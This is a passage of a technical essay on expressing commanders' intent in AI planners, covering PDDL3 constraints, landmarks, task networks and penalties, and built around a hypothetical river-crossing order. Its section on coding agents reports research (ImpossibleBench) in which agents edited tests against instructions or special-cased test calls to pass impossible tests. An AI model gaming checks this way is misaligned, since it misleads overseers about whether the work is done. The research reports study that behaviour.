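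None of this changes the outcome when South Bridge is open or the town is empty, because the original goal stays compulsory and the weights only affect the choice among plans that reach it. Klassen and colleagues also note that their method ignores agents who act at the same time and requires a description detailed enough to register the damage. Most planning models are too sparse for that, because people write them by hand for one task. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) both argue that incomplete goals could become a more serious problem for symbolic planners. Planning models learned from data may contain many more facts for a plan to disturb, though they would also make the disturbance easier to notice before anyone carries out the plan.

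### Coding agents and passing tests

The river order is invented, so it cannot show how often a checkable condition is met without achieving its purpose. There are some figures from software development. Programmers commonly check a change by running tests, which are short pieces of code that compare what the program does with what it should do. "The tests pass" is an end state that anyone can verify. The purpose is software that works and that its maintainers will accept.

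The agents in these experiments are large language models that write and run code. They read the task, the tests and any instructions as text, whereas a classical planner is given a formula that its plan must satisfy. Their failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a symbolic planner would fail. The experiments are more informative about the tests, because a test that leaves out part of the purpose does so whichever kind of agent wrote the code.

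*Research Update* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a small trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average for each task. The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed.

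The agent never saw the tests, so it could not have tailored its code to them. The tests covered only part of what these projects require. The projects are large and have strict standards, and METR notes that agents might do better where standards are looser.

METR (2026) made a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks graded by automated tests. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the results so that 68 percent counted as a full score. On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than on the tests.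 Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR does not think the gap shows a limit on what the models can do, because each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human programmer would. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, which usually means that its problems appeared in the models' training data. That makes the test scores a poor guide to skill. It probably affects METR's main finding less, because that finding compares two verdicts on the same code.

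The maintainers' verdict is also only a stand-in for the purpose. Nearly a third of the human-written changes failed a second review after once being judged good enough, so some of the disagreement between tests and maintainers must come from inconsistency in the maintainers' reviews.

A change that passes the tests but is no use to the project resembles North Bridge with a ruined road behind it. The opposite error, a sound solution that fails the tests, resembles South Bridge. OpenAI points out that tests can be too strict because programmers write them to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. METR found that tests had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 tasks for which maintainers reviewed changes that had failed.

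METR's comparisons concern incomplete tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, investigated what agents do when the tests contradict the task. They altered the tests in existing coding problems so that no correct program could pass. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a second test that contradicted the first. Each version had 349 problems from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter puzzles. The instructions told the agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the agent had disregarded the specification.

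GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench problems with one altered answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, or that counted the test's calls so it could return a different answer the second time. In one case GPT-5 created a type of object that was treated as equal to any text, which satisfied two incompatible tests at once.

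The wording of the instructions made a large difference, at least on the shorter puzzles. When the tests were contradictory and the prompt asked for code that met the specification and passed the tests, GPT-5 passed on 92 percent of these puzzles. Under the strict prompt it passed on 1 percent, while o3 still passed on 33 percent. On the SWE-bench problems, where GPT-5 had passed on 54 percent under the strict prompt, Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task by flagging it for a human. That lowered GPT-5's rate to 9 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought passes close to zero but worsened results on the ordinary problems. All these models date from 2025, and later ones may well behave differently.

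A classical planner with a contradictory goal would report that no plan exists, because no state can both contain a fact and lack it. It would do so only because none of its actions can alter the goal. Suppose the designer of the river planner had written the first condition as "the log shows that the company holds North Bridge" and had included an action for making log entries. The shortest way to satisfy that condition is to make the entry, and a planner would find it without the ingenuity that GPT-5 needed.

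One response to weak tests is to write a better end state. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to do this, built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for each task. Some criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would make the maintainers refuse the change, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. In one task, the agent had to send every warning message in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

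Cognition released the second edition, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October, with larger tasks and 43 percent more blocking criteria. It gives more weight to requirements that the prompt does not state but that an agent could work out from the code, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on the previous edition, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent, down from 53.3 percent. The tasks and the standards both changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to the stricter criteria alone. The score is a weighted total over many criteria, so 45.5 percent does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5 percent of the changes. Cognition does not say how many of the rejected solutions would have passed ordinary tests, so METR's figures measure the gap more directly.

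FrontierCode gives an idea of how much work it takes to bring an end state close to its purpose. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours per task, on code they already maintained. Even so, they could not reduce everything to conditions that are plainly true or false. To assess code quality, Lu and colleagues have a language model score each change against a written description, so part of the check still depends on judgement.

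## Key tasks as required subgoals

The river planner's goal condition leaves out the key tasks, but the commander listed them separately from the end state and presumably wanted the company to carry them out. The U.S. Army has changed its position more than once on how firmly such a list binds a subordinate. Planning researchers have several ways to write a required subgoal, which also differ in how much freedom they leave.

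### From method to key tasks

Before 1997, many American officers included a "method" in their statements of intent instead of key tasks. The Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth taught them to state the purpose, the method, the end state and the risk they would accept. The method was supposed to describe in general terms how the whole force would reach the end state. According to Ryan, many commanders used it to summarise their plan, which the order already described later, in the concept of operations.

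The officers who shortened the intent statement in 1997 replaced the method with key tasks. They defined these as tasks the force must perform, or conditions it must meet, to achieve the purpose in the mission statement. Key tasks were not supposed to depend on any particular course of action. The examples were the operation's tempo and duration, an effect on the enemy, and terrain the force must control.

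Ryan approved of the content of key tasks but wanted to call them "results or ends expected". Officers already used "task" for narrow, exact actions such as seizing or blocking, and he expected them to read "key tasks" the same way. Some Marine writers kept the older word, "method", and in the Marine Corps Association article the commander may still refine the intent by describing a method.

Ryan's worry seems to have been justified. Leakey (2015), in *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent*, reported that key tasks had too often grown into a "laundry list" of everything the commander thought necessary, and staffs couldn't tell which items mattered. Many took the list as an instruction to follow one course of action. Those who tried to compare plans with it didn't know how many tasks to count or how to weight them. Leakey gives no figures, so this is the impression of someone who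 taught tactics at the staff college.

He dates the removal of key tasks to March 2010, when the U.S. Army's planning manual limited the intent to the purpose and the end-state conditions and left the ways of reaching them to the concept of operations. But Baillergeon and Sutherland (2008), in *Tactics 101*, quote that year's edition of the operations manual, which already listed only those two parts. The 2001 edition still included conditions that "apply to all courses of action", with much the same examples as in 1997.

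Leakey thought the Army had dropped key tasks too hastily. A division headquarters sends out warning orders so that its brigades can begin planning before the full order is ready. He argued that once key tasks were gone, brigade commanders learned almost nothing from those warning orders about how the division commander pictured the operation.

Key tasks returned in May 2012 with the U.S. Army's *ADRP 5-0*, which states that "Acceptable courses of action accomplish all key tasks." The corresponding paragraph of the Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) omits that sentence and calls for commanders to give the purpose of each key task.

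Leakey would go further and replace "key tasks" with "approach", meaning a short list of tasks, efforts or effects, each with its purpose or importance. He would leave out an entry such as "Conduct river crossing" because it belongs in the plan. Instead, he would tell the unit to build up combat power quickly on the far side of the river to keep up the tempo of the attack. A unit with that instruction can use any crossing it finds, and it knows that crossing slowly would defeat the purpose.

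### Four ways to write a subgoal

A plan takes the world through a series of states *S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ. An ordinary goal condition tests only the last one. A **trajectory constraint** tests the whole series, and Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, define about ten kinds. Three of them matter most here:

- *always φ*: the condition *φ* is true in every state.
- *sometime φ*: *φ* is true in at least one state.
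- *sometime-before φ ψ*: whenever *φ* is true in a state *S*ᵢ, *ψ* was true in some earlier state *S*ⱼ, with *j* < *i*.

The simplest translation of the river order's key tasks uses *sometime* for all three:

```
(:constraints (and
  (sometime (clear north-road))
  (sometime (controls company ridge))
  (sometime (exists (?b - bridge)
              (controls company ?b)))))
```

The second line is weaker than it looks, because a platoon that climbs the ridge at 0200 and leaves at 0300 satisfies it even if the enemy is back on the ridge by 0400. Using *always* would be too strong, because the company does not control the ridge at the start, so no plan could satisfy the requirement. The designer probably wants something in between, such as that the company controls the ridge in every state where the clock shows 0500 or later.

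A designer could use *sometime-before* to require control of the ridge before the bridge can carry trucks. This constraint applies only if the bridge becomes able to carry trucks, so a plan that never repairs the bridge also satisfies it. The designer therefore has to add a goal that requires the repair.

PDDL3 constraints can mention facts but not actions. Gerevini and Long saw some value in letting a constraint require a particular action but left this out of the language. "Clear the north road" therefore becomes "the north road is clear at some point". If the road is already clear at midnight, *S*₀ satisfies the constraint without any action. A human subordinate would probably read the order the same way.

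A **landmark** is a condition that every plan reaching a given goal must make true at some point. Nobody needs to specify it, because it follows from the initial state, the available actions and the goal. A fact that is false at the start is a landmark if removing every action that adds it leaves no plan that can reach the goal.

Determining exactly whether a fact is a landmark can be as hard as solving the planning problem itself, so planners often simplify the problem by ignoring the facts that each action deletes. Facts then only accumulate, which makes the goal easier to reach. If the planner can't reach the goal without a particular fact in this easier problem, it can't in the real one either. This method never reports a false landmark, although it can miss real ones. Planners use the landmarks they find to estimate the distance to the goal, since a state with five left to achieve is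 probably further away than a state with two.

In a **task network**, the designer gives the planner an initial set of tasks. Some are actions the agent can take directly. Others are compound tasks, and the designer supplies one or more methods for each. A method lists subtasks, usually with an order among them, and may include conditions for when it applies. The planner replaces compound tasks with the subtasks of some method until only actions are left.

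Suppose the task is to open a crossing, and the designer has written one method for it: clear the north road, take the ridge, seize North Bridge, repair the deck. The planner will then produce only plans of that form. Even if it has all the actions needed to secure South Bridge, a plan made of those actions is not a solution, because no method generates it. Task networks therefore suit drills and standard procedures, where somebody has already worked out how to do the job and doesn't want the agent to improvise.

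A **goal network** also has ordered parts, but each part is a condition to bring about. The designer might require a clear north road first, then control of the ridge, then possession of the bridge. The planner can use any actions that achieve each condition, and it skips a condition that is already true. A designer could write roughly the same requirements with *sometime* and *sometime-before*. The main practical difference is that a planner with a goal network can work on one condition at a time.

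### Necessary tasks and ordered tasks

No plan can reach the goal without achieving its landmarks, while the company has to carry out a key task because someone ordered it. This difference disappears when a designer writes both as constraints. Gerevini and Long describe adding a condition that every optimal plan would satisfy anyway, to narrow the planner's search. They also describe adding a legal requirement or an operating procedure, which an agent could physically ignore but must respect. *PDDL3.0*, the International Planning Competition's short official summary of the language, lists much the same two uses for hard constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy.

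A planner given "sometime the company controls the ridge" therefore has no way to determine whether the designer meant that the company will need the ridge in any case, or that it must take the ridge even if it turns out not to need it. The difference doesn't matter as long as the commander is right that the company will need the ridge.

Military writers have also conflated the two ideas. The 1997 definition of key tasks reads almost like a definition of landmarks, since it covers what the force must do to succeed whichever course of action it follows. If key tasks were landmarks, the 2012 rule would be redundant, because no course of action could succeed without accomplishing them. The rule has an effect only when a key task is unnecessary. A commander who lists a key task predicts that the force will need to do it and also orders the force to do it, and the order still applies if the prediction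 is wrong.

In the river order, whether a task is a landmark depends on the goal. Suppose the opposing force has guns in the valley that can hit North Bridge, and the company can drive them off only from the ridge. If the planner removes every action that gives the company control of the ridge, no plan can put North Bridge out of enemy range and reach the end state, so control of the ridge is a landmark for the end state. Now suppose the goal is the purpose, to have the column in the town by noon, and South Bridge is intact and unguarded. The planner can remove the same actions and the column can still cross in the south, so control of the ridge is not a landmark for the purpose. If the north road is the only way to North Bridge, it too is a landmark for the end state but not for the purpose.

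The third key task, control of a crossing, is the only one of the three that the purpose requires, assuming the column will drive only onto a bridge that the company has secured. Under that assumption, every plan that gets the trucks to the town involves the company controlling North Bridge or South Bridge. Control of at least one bridge is therefore a landmark, although control of a particular bridge is not. It is also a landmark for the end state, because a company that holds North Bridge controls a crossing. The task's wording seemed careless next to the end state, but the purpose would not require the task if it named a specific bridge.

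Whether the ridge is a key task in this order depends on which Army definition is used. In 1997, key tasks were whatever the force had to do to achieve the purpose in the mission statement. The company's purpose is to open a crossing, so the ridge is not a key task once South Bridge is available. It is a key task under the definition used since 2012, which covers whatever the force must do to reach the end state.

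### Hard tasks in the five cases

In the first case, South Bridge is open. The end state and the key tasks each rule out the plan called South, which does not involve North Bridge. If the designer replaced the end state with the purpose but kept the key tasks as hard constraints, the plan would still have to include clearing the north road and taking the ridge. On the midnight estimates, the best plan that attempts both is Split, with a probability of 0.8 that the column arrives, while South has 0.9. The company would accept a lower chance of reaching the town in order to attempt two tasks that only North Bridge requires.

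The designer can avoid this by wording the tasks as results:

```
(sometime (exists (?b - bridge)
  (and (controls company ?b)
       (road-clear-to ?b)
       (out-of-enemy-range ?b))))
```

All three conditions apply to the same bridge, which can be either of the two. The plan South satisfies this constraint, so a planner whose goal is the purpose can choose it, but one whose goal is still the original end state can't, however well the designer words the tasks.

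When shelling has ruined the road beyond North Bridge, the company can still complete every key task and reach the end state, and the planner reports success as before, because none of the tasks concerns the far side of the river. The planner also reports success when the town is empty, but the company wastes slightly more effort because it now takes the ridge as well as the bridge. A longer list of key tasks might have included the road to the town, but adding tasks in this way leads to the lists Leakey complained about.

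The fourth case is the strongest argument against treating key tasks as hard constraints. The opposing force has left the valley, and the company needs every soldier at North Bridge to make it fit for trucks by 0600. The planner finds a plan when given only the goal condition. If control of the ridge is added as a hard constraint, the company has to send a platoon uphill and can't finish the repair in time, so the planner finds no solution. Under the 2012 rule, the company then has no acceptable course of action, although it could still achieve both the end state and the purpose.

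The four constructs handle the ridge differently here:

| Construct | How the ridge gets into it | What happens once the valley is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard trajectory constraint | The designer writes it in | The company must still take the ridge |
| Landmark | The planner derives it from the facts | It disappears when the planner repeats the calculation |
| Task network | A method for opening the crossing includes it | The company takes the ridge unless another method leaves it out |
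| Goal network | The designer makes it one of the conditions | The company must still control the ridge, by any means |

In the fifth case, shelling the village will block the column's road. Neither way of taking the village violates a key task, so hard key tasks don't help the planner choose between them. An *always* constraint on the road would work in the same way as an avoid condition. With a task network, the designer can instead write a method for clearing villages on foot and none for shelling them. The planner then chooses correctly without any information about the column, but it would also clear the next village on foot, at greater risk to the soldiers, even if no one needed the road there.

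### Giving each task a purpose

The U.S. Army now asks commanders to state a purpose for each task, which offers a way to tell when a task has become unnecessary. These purposes are mostly narrower than the purpose of the operation. In 2012, the Army wanted the purpose of each of a unit's main tasks to link that task to another task, an objective or an end-state condition. A sample plan in *FM 101-5*, the Army's 1997 staff manual, shows a chain of such links. Artillery isolates a stretch of the enemy's line so that one brigade can break through there. That brigade breaks through to make room for a second, tank-heavy brigade to pass. The second brigade seizes an objective, which the division holds to protect the flank of a larger attack.

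Some planners already keep records of this kind, called causal links. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true because a later action, or the goal, requires it. The planner uses the link to notice when some other action would undo the fact too early. A commander's note about the purpose of a task could take the same form. For the river order, the notes might be:

- Clear the north road so that engineers can reach North Bridge.
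- Control the ridge to keep hostile fire off North Bridge.
- Gain control of a crossing so that the column can get over the river.

The planner also needs a rule for using them, and the simplest is that a task lapses once its purpose is secure without it. If the opposing force leaves the valley and can't return before noon, no hostile fire can reach the bridge, so the ridge task lapses and the platoon can work on the deck. This rule solves the fourth case without anyone having to predict that the enemy would leave.

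The notes help less in the other cases. When South Bridge is open, the planner can tell from the third note that either bridge will do, but the first two lead back to North Bridge, which the end state still requires. When the road beyond is ruined, the planner gets no warning from the third note, because the column can still cross the river at North Bridge. If the commander had instead written "so that the column can reach the town", the planner would have had a reason to check the road. No note of this sort would help with the empty town, because the column can still drive there.

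### Intent in the CADET planning aid

At least one military planning program gives its tasks something like a purpose. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, which a contractor began developing for the U.S. Army in 1996. An officer gives the program a sketch of an operation and its main goals. CADET expands them into a schedule of up to hundreds of tasks, including likely enemy reactions and expected losses, in about 20 seconds on a laptop of the time. It uses something close to a task network, in which a compound task can have several methods, and CADET chooses among them according to the forces available.

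Supporting attacks caused a difficulty because the force that makes one is usually too weak to destroy or even defeat the enemy in front of it, and its job is to help the main attack succeed. Ground and colleagues already had a rule that let a unit break off once the enemy's strength had fallen to a certain level, but they found this too limited. They extended the set of tasks so that a task could include its intent. An "attack to attrit", for example, wears the enemy down without trying to remove it completely, so CADET calculates a different duration and different losses for both sides. Artillery tasks have similar variants for firing to suppress the enemy, to mask a movement, to defeat or to destroy. At the river, shelling the village only to suppress its defenders would presumably leave less rubble on the column's road than shelling to destroy them.

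Ground and colleagues judged that adding intent made the tasks much more widely applicable. They also tested the whole program, CADET, against human staffs on five scenarios, each an attack by a brigade. Nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded the plans from 0 to 10 without being told that a computer had helped with any of them. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, a very small difference given the standard deviation of about 2. A staff typically spent about 16 person-hours on each plan, while CADET took under two minutes, plus about 20 minutes of light editing by a retired officer. The judges graded only finished plans, so the result doesn't show how much the added intent contributed.

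The intent in these tasks is also narrower than the purpose a commander would give. It determines what the attack should do to the enemy and therefore how long the attack lasts. The officer who orders a supporting attack wants the main attack to succeed, but "attack to attrit" leaves out that reason. If the main attack succeeded early, the supporting force would not know from the label alone that it should stop.

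### What optional tasks can lose

The designer can also turn every key task into a preference that a plan may violate at a penalty. The planner then skips the ridge whenever taking it would be worse than incurring the penalty, which gives the right answer in the fourth case. In the first case, the company can go south only if the designer has also made the purpose, rather than the end state, the planner's goal.

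The danger is that a task may matter to someone outside the planner's model. Suppose a neighbouring company intends to march up the valley at 0700, trusting that friendly troops will be on the ridge. The river planner has no facts about that company, so it drops the ridge task because the task contributes nothing to its own goal. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to weigh this risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation before they act on their own initiative.

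Attaching a purpose to the task can even make this mistake more likely. If the commander writes only that the ridge keeps hostile fire off North Bridge, an agent that finds the bridge safe seems to have permission to leave the ridge empty. The commander would have to mention the neighbouring company as well, and trying to include every use that somebody might make of every task would soon mean writing long lists again.

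Ground and colleagues designed CADET for a different problem, but its method partly solves this one. When the program can't find a plan without using the same troops or guns twice, it marks the activity as questionable and continues. The officer can accept or correct the conflict after seeing the complete plan. The river planner could treat the ridge the same way, producing a plan that sends everyone to the bridge, marking the missing task, and leaving the decision to an officer who may know about the neighbouring company. This works only if the officer can be reached by radio at 0300 and answers while there is still time to repair the deck.

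## Purpose as a utility or preference

A planner that is free to leave the ridge empty needs a ranking of outcomes, because a list of true-or-false conditions does not show how much leaving it empty matters. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) relates goals to such a ranking by treating a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, all else being equal. On this view, an end state summarizes the commander's preferences, and a designer who knows the purpose can write them down more fully.

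### Preferring a condition, all else being equal

An agent may prefer some outcomes that don't achieve its goal to some that do. Wellman and Doyle's example is the hungry monkey, a stock character in planning research whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later, so many of them are worse than many outcomes without bananas. A planner that considers only whether the monkey gets bananas may therefore choose badly, and anyone who treats goals as the final standard will find nothing wrong with its choice.

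The simple reading does even worse with two goals. Doyle and Wellman (1994) proved in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* that this reading makes all outcomes that satisfy some goals and fail others equally good. Suppose the river commander wants to hold North Bridge and to get the column into the town. The bridge goal makes holding only the bridge at least as good as getting only the column through, and the column goal makes the reverse true. The agent then has no reason to prefer relieving the town to holding a useless bridge.

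Wellman and Doyle therefore compare only outcomes that match in every other respect. They describe an outcome as a pair, in which one part records whether the condition *γ* holds and the other part, *b*, records everything else the agent cares about. The condition *γ* is a goal if, for every *b*,

(*γ*, *b*) ⪰ (not *γ*, *b*)

whenever both outcomes are possible. The symbol ⪰ means "is at least as good as". If the outcome with *γ* is strictly better for at least one *b*, then *γ* is a strict goal. Other circumstances can make a goal irrelevant, but they can never make the agent prefer to fail it.

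Some sensible instructions do not pass this test. Most people prefer to wear a raincoat when they are out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise, so neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest lengthening the goal to "either I am not out in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat", adopting the raincoat as a goal only for outcomes in which it is raining, or stating the deeper goal that explains the preference, "I am dry".

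Holding North Bridge is like wearing a raincoat in that its value depends on the circumstances. The commander wants to hold the bridge if the column can drive on from there. But if guarding a useless bridge is a burden in itself, the commander would prefer not to hold it once the road beyond is ruined, so holding it is not a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense. The same repairs to the goal statement are available. The first two require the commander to think of the road in advance, but stating the deeper goal, that the column reaches the town, does not.

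Whether a condition counts as a goal can also depend on how the designer describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle construct a description in which wearing a raincoat does become a goal. It leaves out the fact of being out in the rain and instead records two combined facts, "wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain". With those held fixed, only rainy outcomes can be compared, and in those wearing a raincoat is always preferred. Another of their results implies that some other description would make going without a raincoat a goal. A model of the river that contained only outcomes with an open road would be biased in the same way. Every comparison would favour holding North Bridge, because the designer had left out the cases in which holding it is pointless.

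Wellman and Doyle remark that achieving even a genuine goal need not raise expected utility, since doing so may have other consequences. Suppose that guarding a bridge takes no resources, so that holding it remains a goal, though an irrelevant one, when the road is ruined and the bridge is useless. The company would still lose soldiers in taking it, so all else would not be equal.

The parts of a goal need not be goals themselves. The river commander wants a bridge that the company holds and that can carry trucks. A bridge that can carry trucks but that the enemy still holds is arguably worse than a broken one, so a planner should not count the repair as progress in itself.

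Goals defined this way leave much of the ranking undecided. One outcome ranks above another only if it satisfies every goal the other does and matches it in everything else. The company therefore cannot tell from its goals alone whether to prefer the column without the bridge or the bridge without the column, so somebody has to specify how much each goal matters.

### A utility function built around goals

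Haddawy and Hanks designed their utility model to add this information while keeping the goals visible to the planner. In its simplest version, the utility of an outcome *c* is a weighted sum:

*U*(*c*) = *k*₁*U*₁(*c*) + … + *k*ₙ*U*ₙ(*c*) + *k*ᵣ*U*ᵣ(*c*).

Each of the terms *U*₁ to *U*ₙ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the outcome satisfies one goal. The last term measures how well the outcome conserves resources such as fuel. The ratio of two terms' weights is the rate at which the agent will trade one for the other.

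A goal can be partly satisfied. In one of their examples, the agent should put block B on top of a red block, and it scores 0.7 if it puts B on a block of another colour. A goal can also lose value with time. It keeps its full value up to a deadline, then loses value until a later time, after which achieving it is worth nothing. If the column's arrival is worth 1 until noon and the value falls evenly to 0 at 1600, arriving at 1300 is worth 0.75 and arriving at one minute past noon is worth about 0.996. A goal condition of arriving by noon would count even the one-minute delay as a failure.

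The sum is valid only if the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on whether the agent satisfies the others. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that must be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. Neither condition is any use without the other, so the designer has to treat them as a single goal. The three conditions at North Bridge form a single goal for the same reason.

Analysts obtain utilities by asking the decision maker about gambles. For the river, an analyst might offer the commander a choice between a column that is certain to arrive at 1400 and a gamble in which it arrives at noon with probability *x* and otherwise never arrives. If the commander is indifferent when *x* is 0.5, then arriving at 1400 is worth 0.5. The answer depends on how the commander feels about both risk and lateness, and commanders are supposed to convey both. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad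 and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of mission command in which leaders set a risk threshold as well as giving their intent. A goal condition cannot represent that threshold.

A utility function can make the search slower, but some planners use the goals inside it to save work. PYRRHUS, which Williamson and Hanks (1994) describe in *Utility-Directed Planning*, estimates the best result that any completion of a partial plan could give and drops the plan if another is certain to do better. Haddawy and Hanks report tests on variations of 13 cargo-delivery problems. When the deadline was generous, finding the best plan was harder than finding any plan that met the goal, but it was easier when the deadline was so tight that every plan would miss it. A second planner, DRIPS, handles uncertain results by comparing families of plans at once. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 possible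 plans, it eliminated 89 percent without evaluating them individually.

### Goals that a plan may leave unmet

Once goals have values, a planner can skip those that are not worth pursuing. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) gives every goal a value and every action a cost, and its planner tries to maximize the total value achieved minus the total cost. In the running example, a truck has three packages for four places that each need one, and the deliveries are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100. The best plan skips the place worth 50 and visits the other three, for a total value of 500. Doing nothing is also a valid plan, which matters at the river because a company with a compulsory goal can't decide to stay where it is.

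PDDL3 offers a similar facility in its preferences, the conditions that a plan may violate at a penalty. Gerevini and Long chose numerical penalties over a purely qualitative ranking because they are simple and let a competition rank plans unambiguously. For the river order, with the purpose three times as important as the end state, a designer could write:

```
(:constraints (and
  (preference end-state
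    (sometime (and (clock h0600)
                   (holds company north-bridge)
                   (can-carry-trucks north-bridge)
                   (out-of-enemy-range north-bridge))))
  (preference purpose
    (sometime (and (clock h1200)
                   (in-town column))))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 1 (is-violated end-state))
     (* 3 (is-violated purpose))))
```

The model now has to run until noon and include actions for driving the column. The planner must then account for the road from the bridge to the town, because the trucks need it to reach the place named in the preference.

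Small differences in the wording of a preference can change the penalty for a plan. Gerevini and Long compare two ways to write a preference that every tourist in a group visit Paris. A single preference about the whole group gives the same penalty whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do, while a separate preference for each tourist gives a penalty that grows with every absence. The river designer faces the same choice about a column of twenty trucks, since the order does not specify whether nineteen would be enough.

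Penalties in PDDL3 also don't depend on the degree of violation, so a column that is a minute late incurs the same penalty as one that never arrives. Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, approximated a penalty that grows with time by giving a goal several deadlines. If missing noon, 1300 and 1400 each adds a penalty of 1, a column that arrives at 1230 incurs a total penalty of 1 and one that never arrives incurs 3.

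Planning researchers still use penalties of this kind. In *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), a planner that applies two updates in the less preferred order must incur a penalty before extending the plan.

### Penalties for North, Split and South

PDDL3 assumes that results are certain, but those of the company's three midnight plans are not. The natural extension is to multiply each penalty by the probability of incurring it. Let *g* be the penalty for missing the end state and *p* the penalty for missing the purpose. The expected penalties are:

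- North: 0.2*g* + 0.5*p*
- Split: 0.5*g* + 0.2*p*
- South: *g* + 0.1*p*

North has a lower expected penalty than Split when 0.3*p* is less than 0.3*g*, so when *p* is less than *g*. South has a lower expected penalty than Split when 0.1*p* is more than 0.5*g*, so when *p* is more than 5*g*. Split is best when *p* is between *g* and 5*g*. The table gives one example from each range, with *g* set to 1.

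| Penalty for missing the purpose | North | Split | South | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.05 | North |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Split |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | South |

Suppose the designer sets *g* to zero, because the commander wants the bridge only for the sake of the column. The expected penalty is then *p* times the probability that the column fails to arrive, and South is best whatever the value of *p*. This is the same two-valued utility as a goal condition, but applied to the column instead of the bridge, so the improvement comes from changing the aim rather than from the numerical weights. The weights matter only when the column competes with something else, such as the soldiers' lives, lateness or the bridge itself.

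There may be good reasons to keep *g* above zero. Other units may have plans that depend on the company being at North Bridge at 0600, or the commander may need the bridge the following day. Neither reason is in the order, so *g* has to stand for whatever reasons the commander left out.

Adding the two penalties also assumes that the bridge is worth the same whether or not the column gets through. Benton allows goals whose values depend on one another. A hotel reservation in Hawaii, for example, is worth much more to someone who has a ticket there. Suppose the column's arrival is worth *p*, and holding the bridge adds *g* only if the column also arrives. South is then worth 0.9*p*, while Split is worth 0.8*p* plus *g* times the probability of achieving both. Given the midnight figures, that probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so South becomes the better plan once *p* exceeds some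 value between 3*g* and 5*g*. If *p* is 4*g*, the company can't tell which plan is better without learning how often both goals are achieved together.

### The penalties in the five cases

The stipulated cases have no uncertainty, but the company must still weigh casualties against the penalty. Otherwise it would fight for even the smallest reduction in penalty.

With South Bridge open, the company can go south and incur the penalty *g*. It could also attack North Bridge, which would avoid the penalty if it succeeded but would lose soldiers. The company goes south if the expected losses outweigh *g*. Here *g* is, in effect, the losses the commander would accept for a bridge the column does not need. Few commanders would recognise that figure in the order "the company holds North Bridge".

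When shelling has ruined the road beyond the bridge, the column will not arrive whatever the company does. Every plan incurs *p*, so *p* doesn't affect the choice. If *g* outweighs the casualties, the company still attacks, which is the same mistake a goal condition would have produced, though the planner's output now lists the purpose as violated. Making the bridge's value depend on the column's arrival would have prevented the attack, because the bridge would then be worth nothing without the column, and staying put would cause no casualties.

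A utility works best in cases like the village across North Bridge. Shelling the village satisfies the end state but incurs the penalty *p*, since the rubble blocks the column. Clearing it on foot loses more soldiers but incurs no penalty. The company clears the village on foot unless the extra losses outweigh *p*. The same utility would score shelling higher at a village whose road nobody needed, so the designer doesn't have to choose one method for every village.

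If the ridge no longer matters but leaving it empty has its own penalty, the company leaves it empty as long as that penalty is smaller than *g*, because putting a platoon there would prevent the repair that the end state requires.

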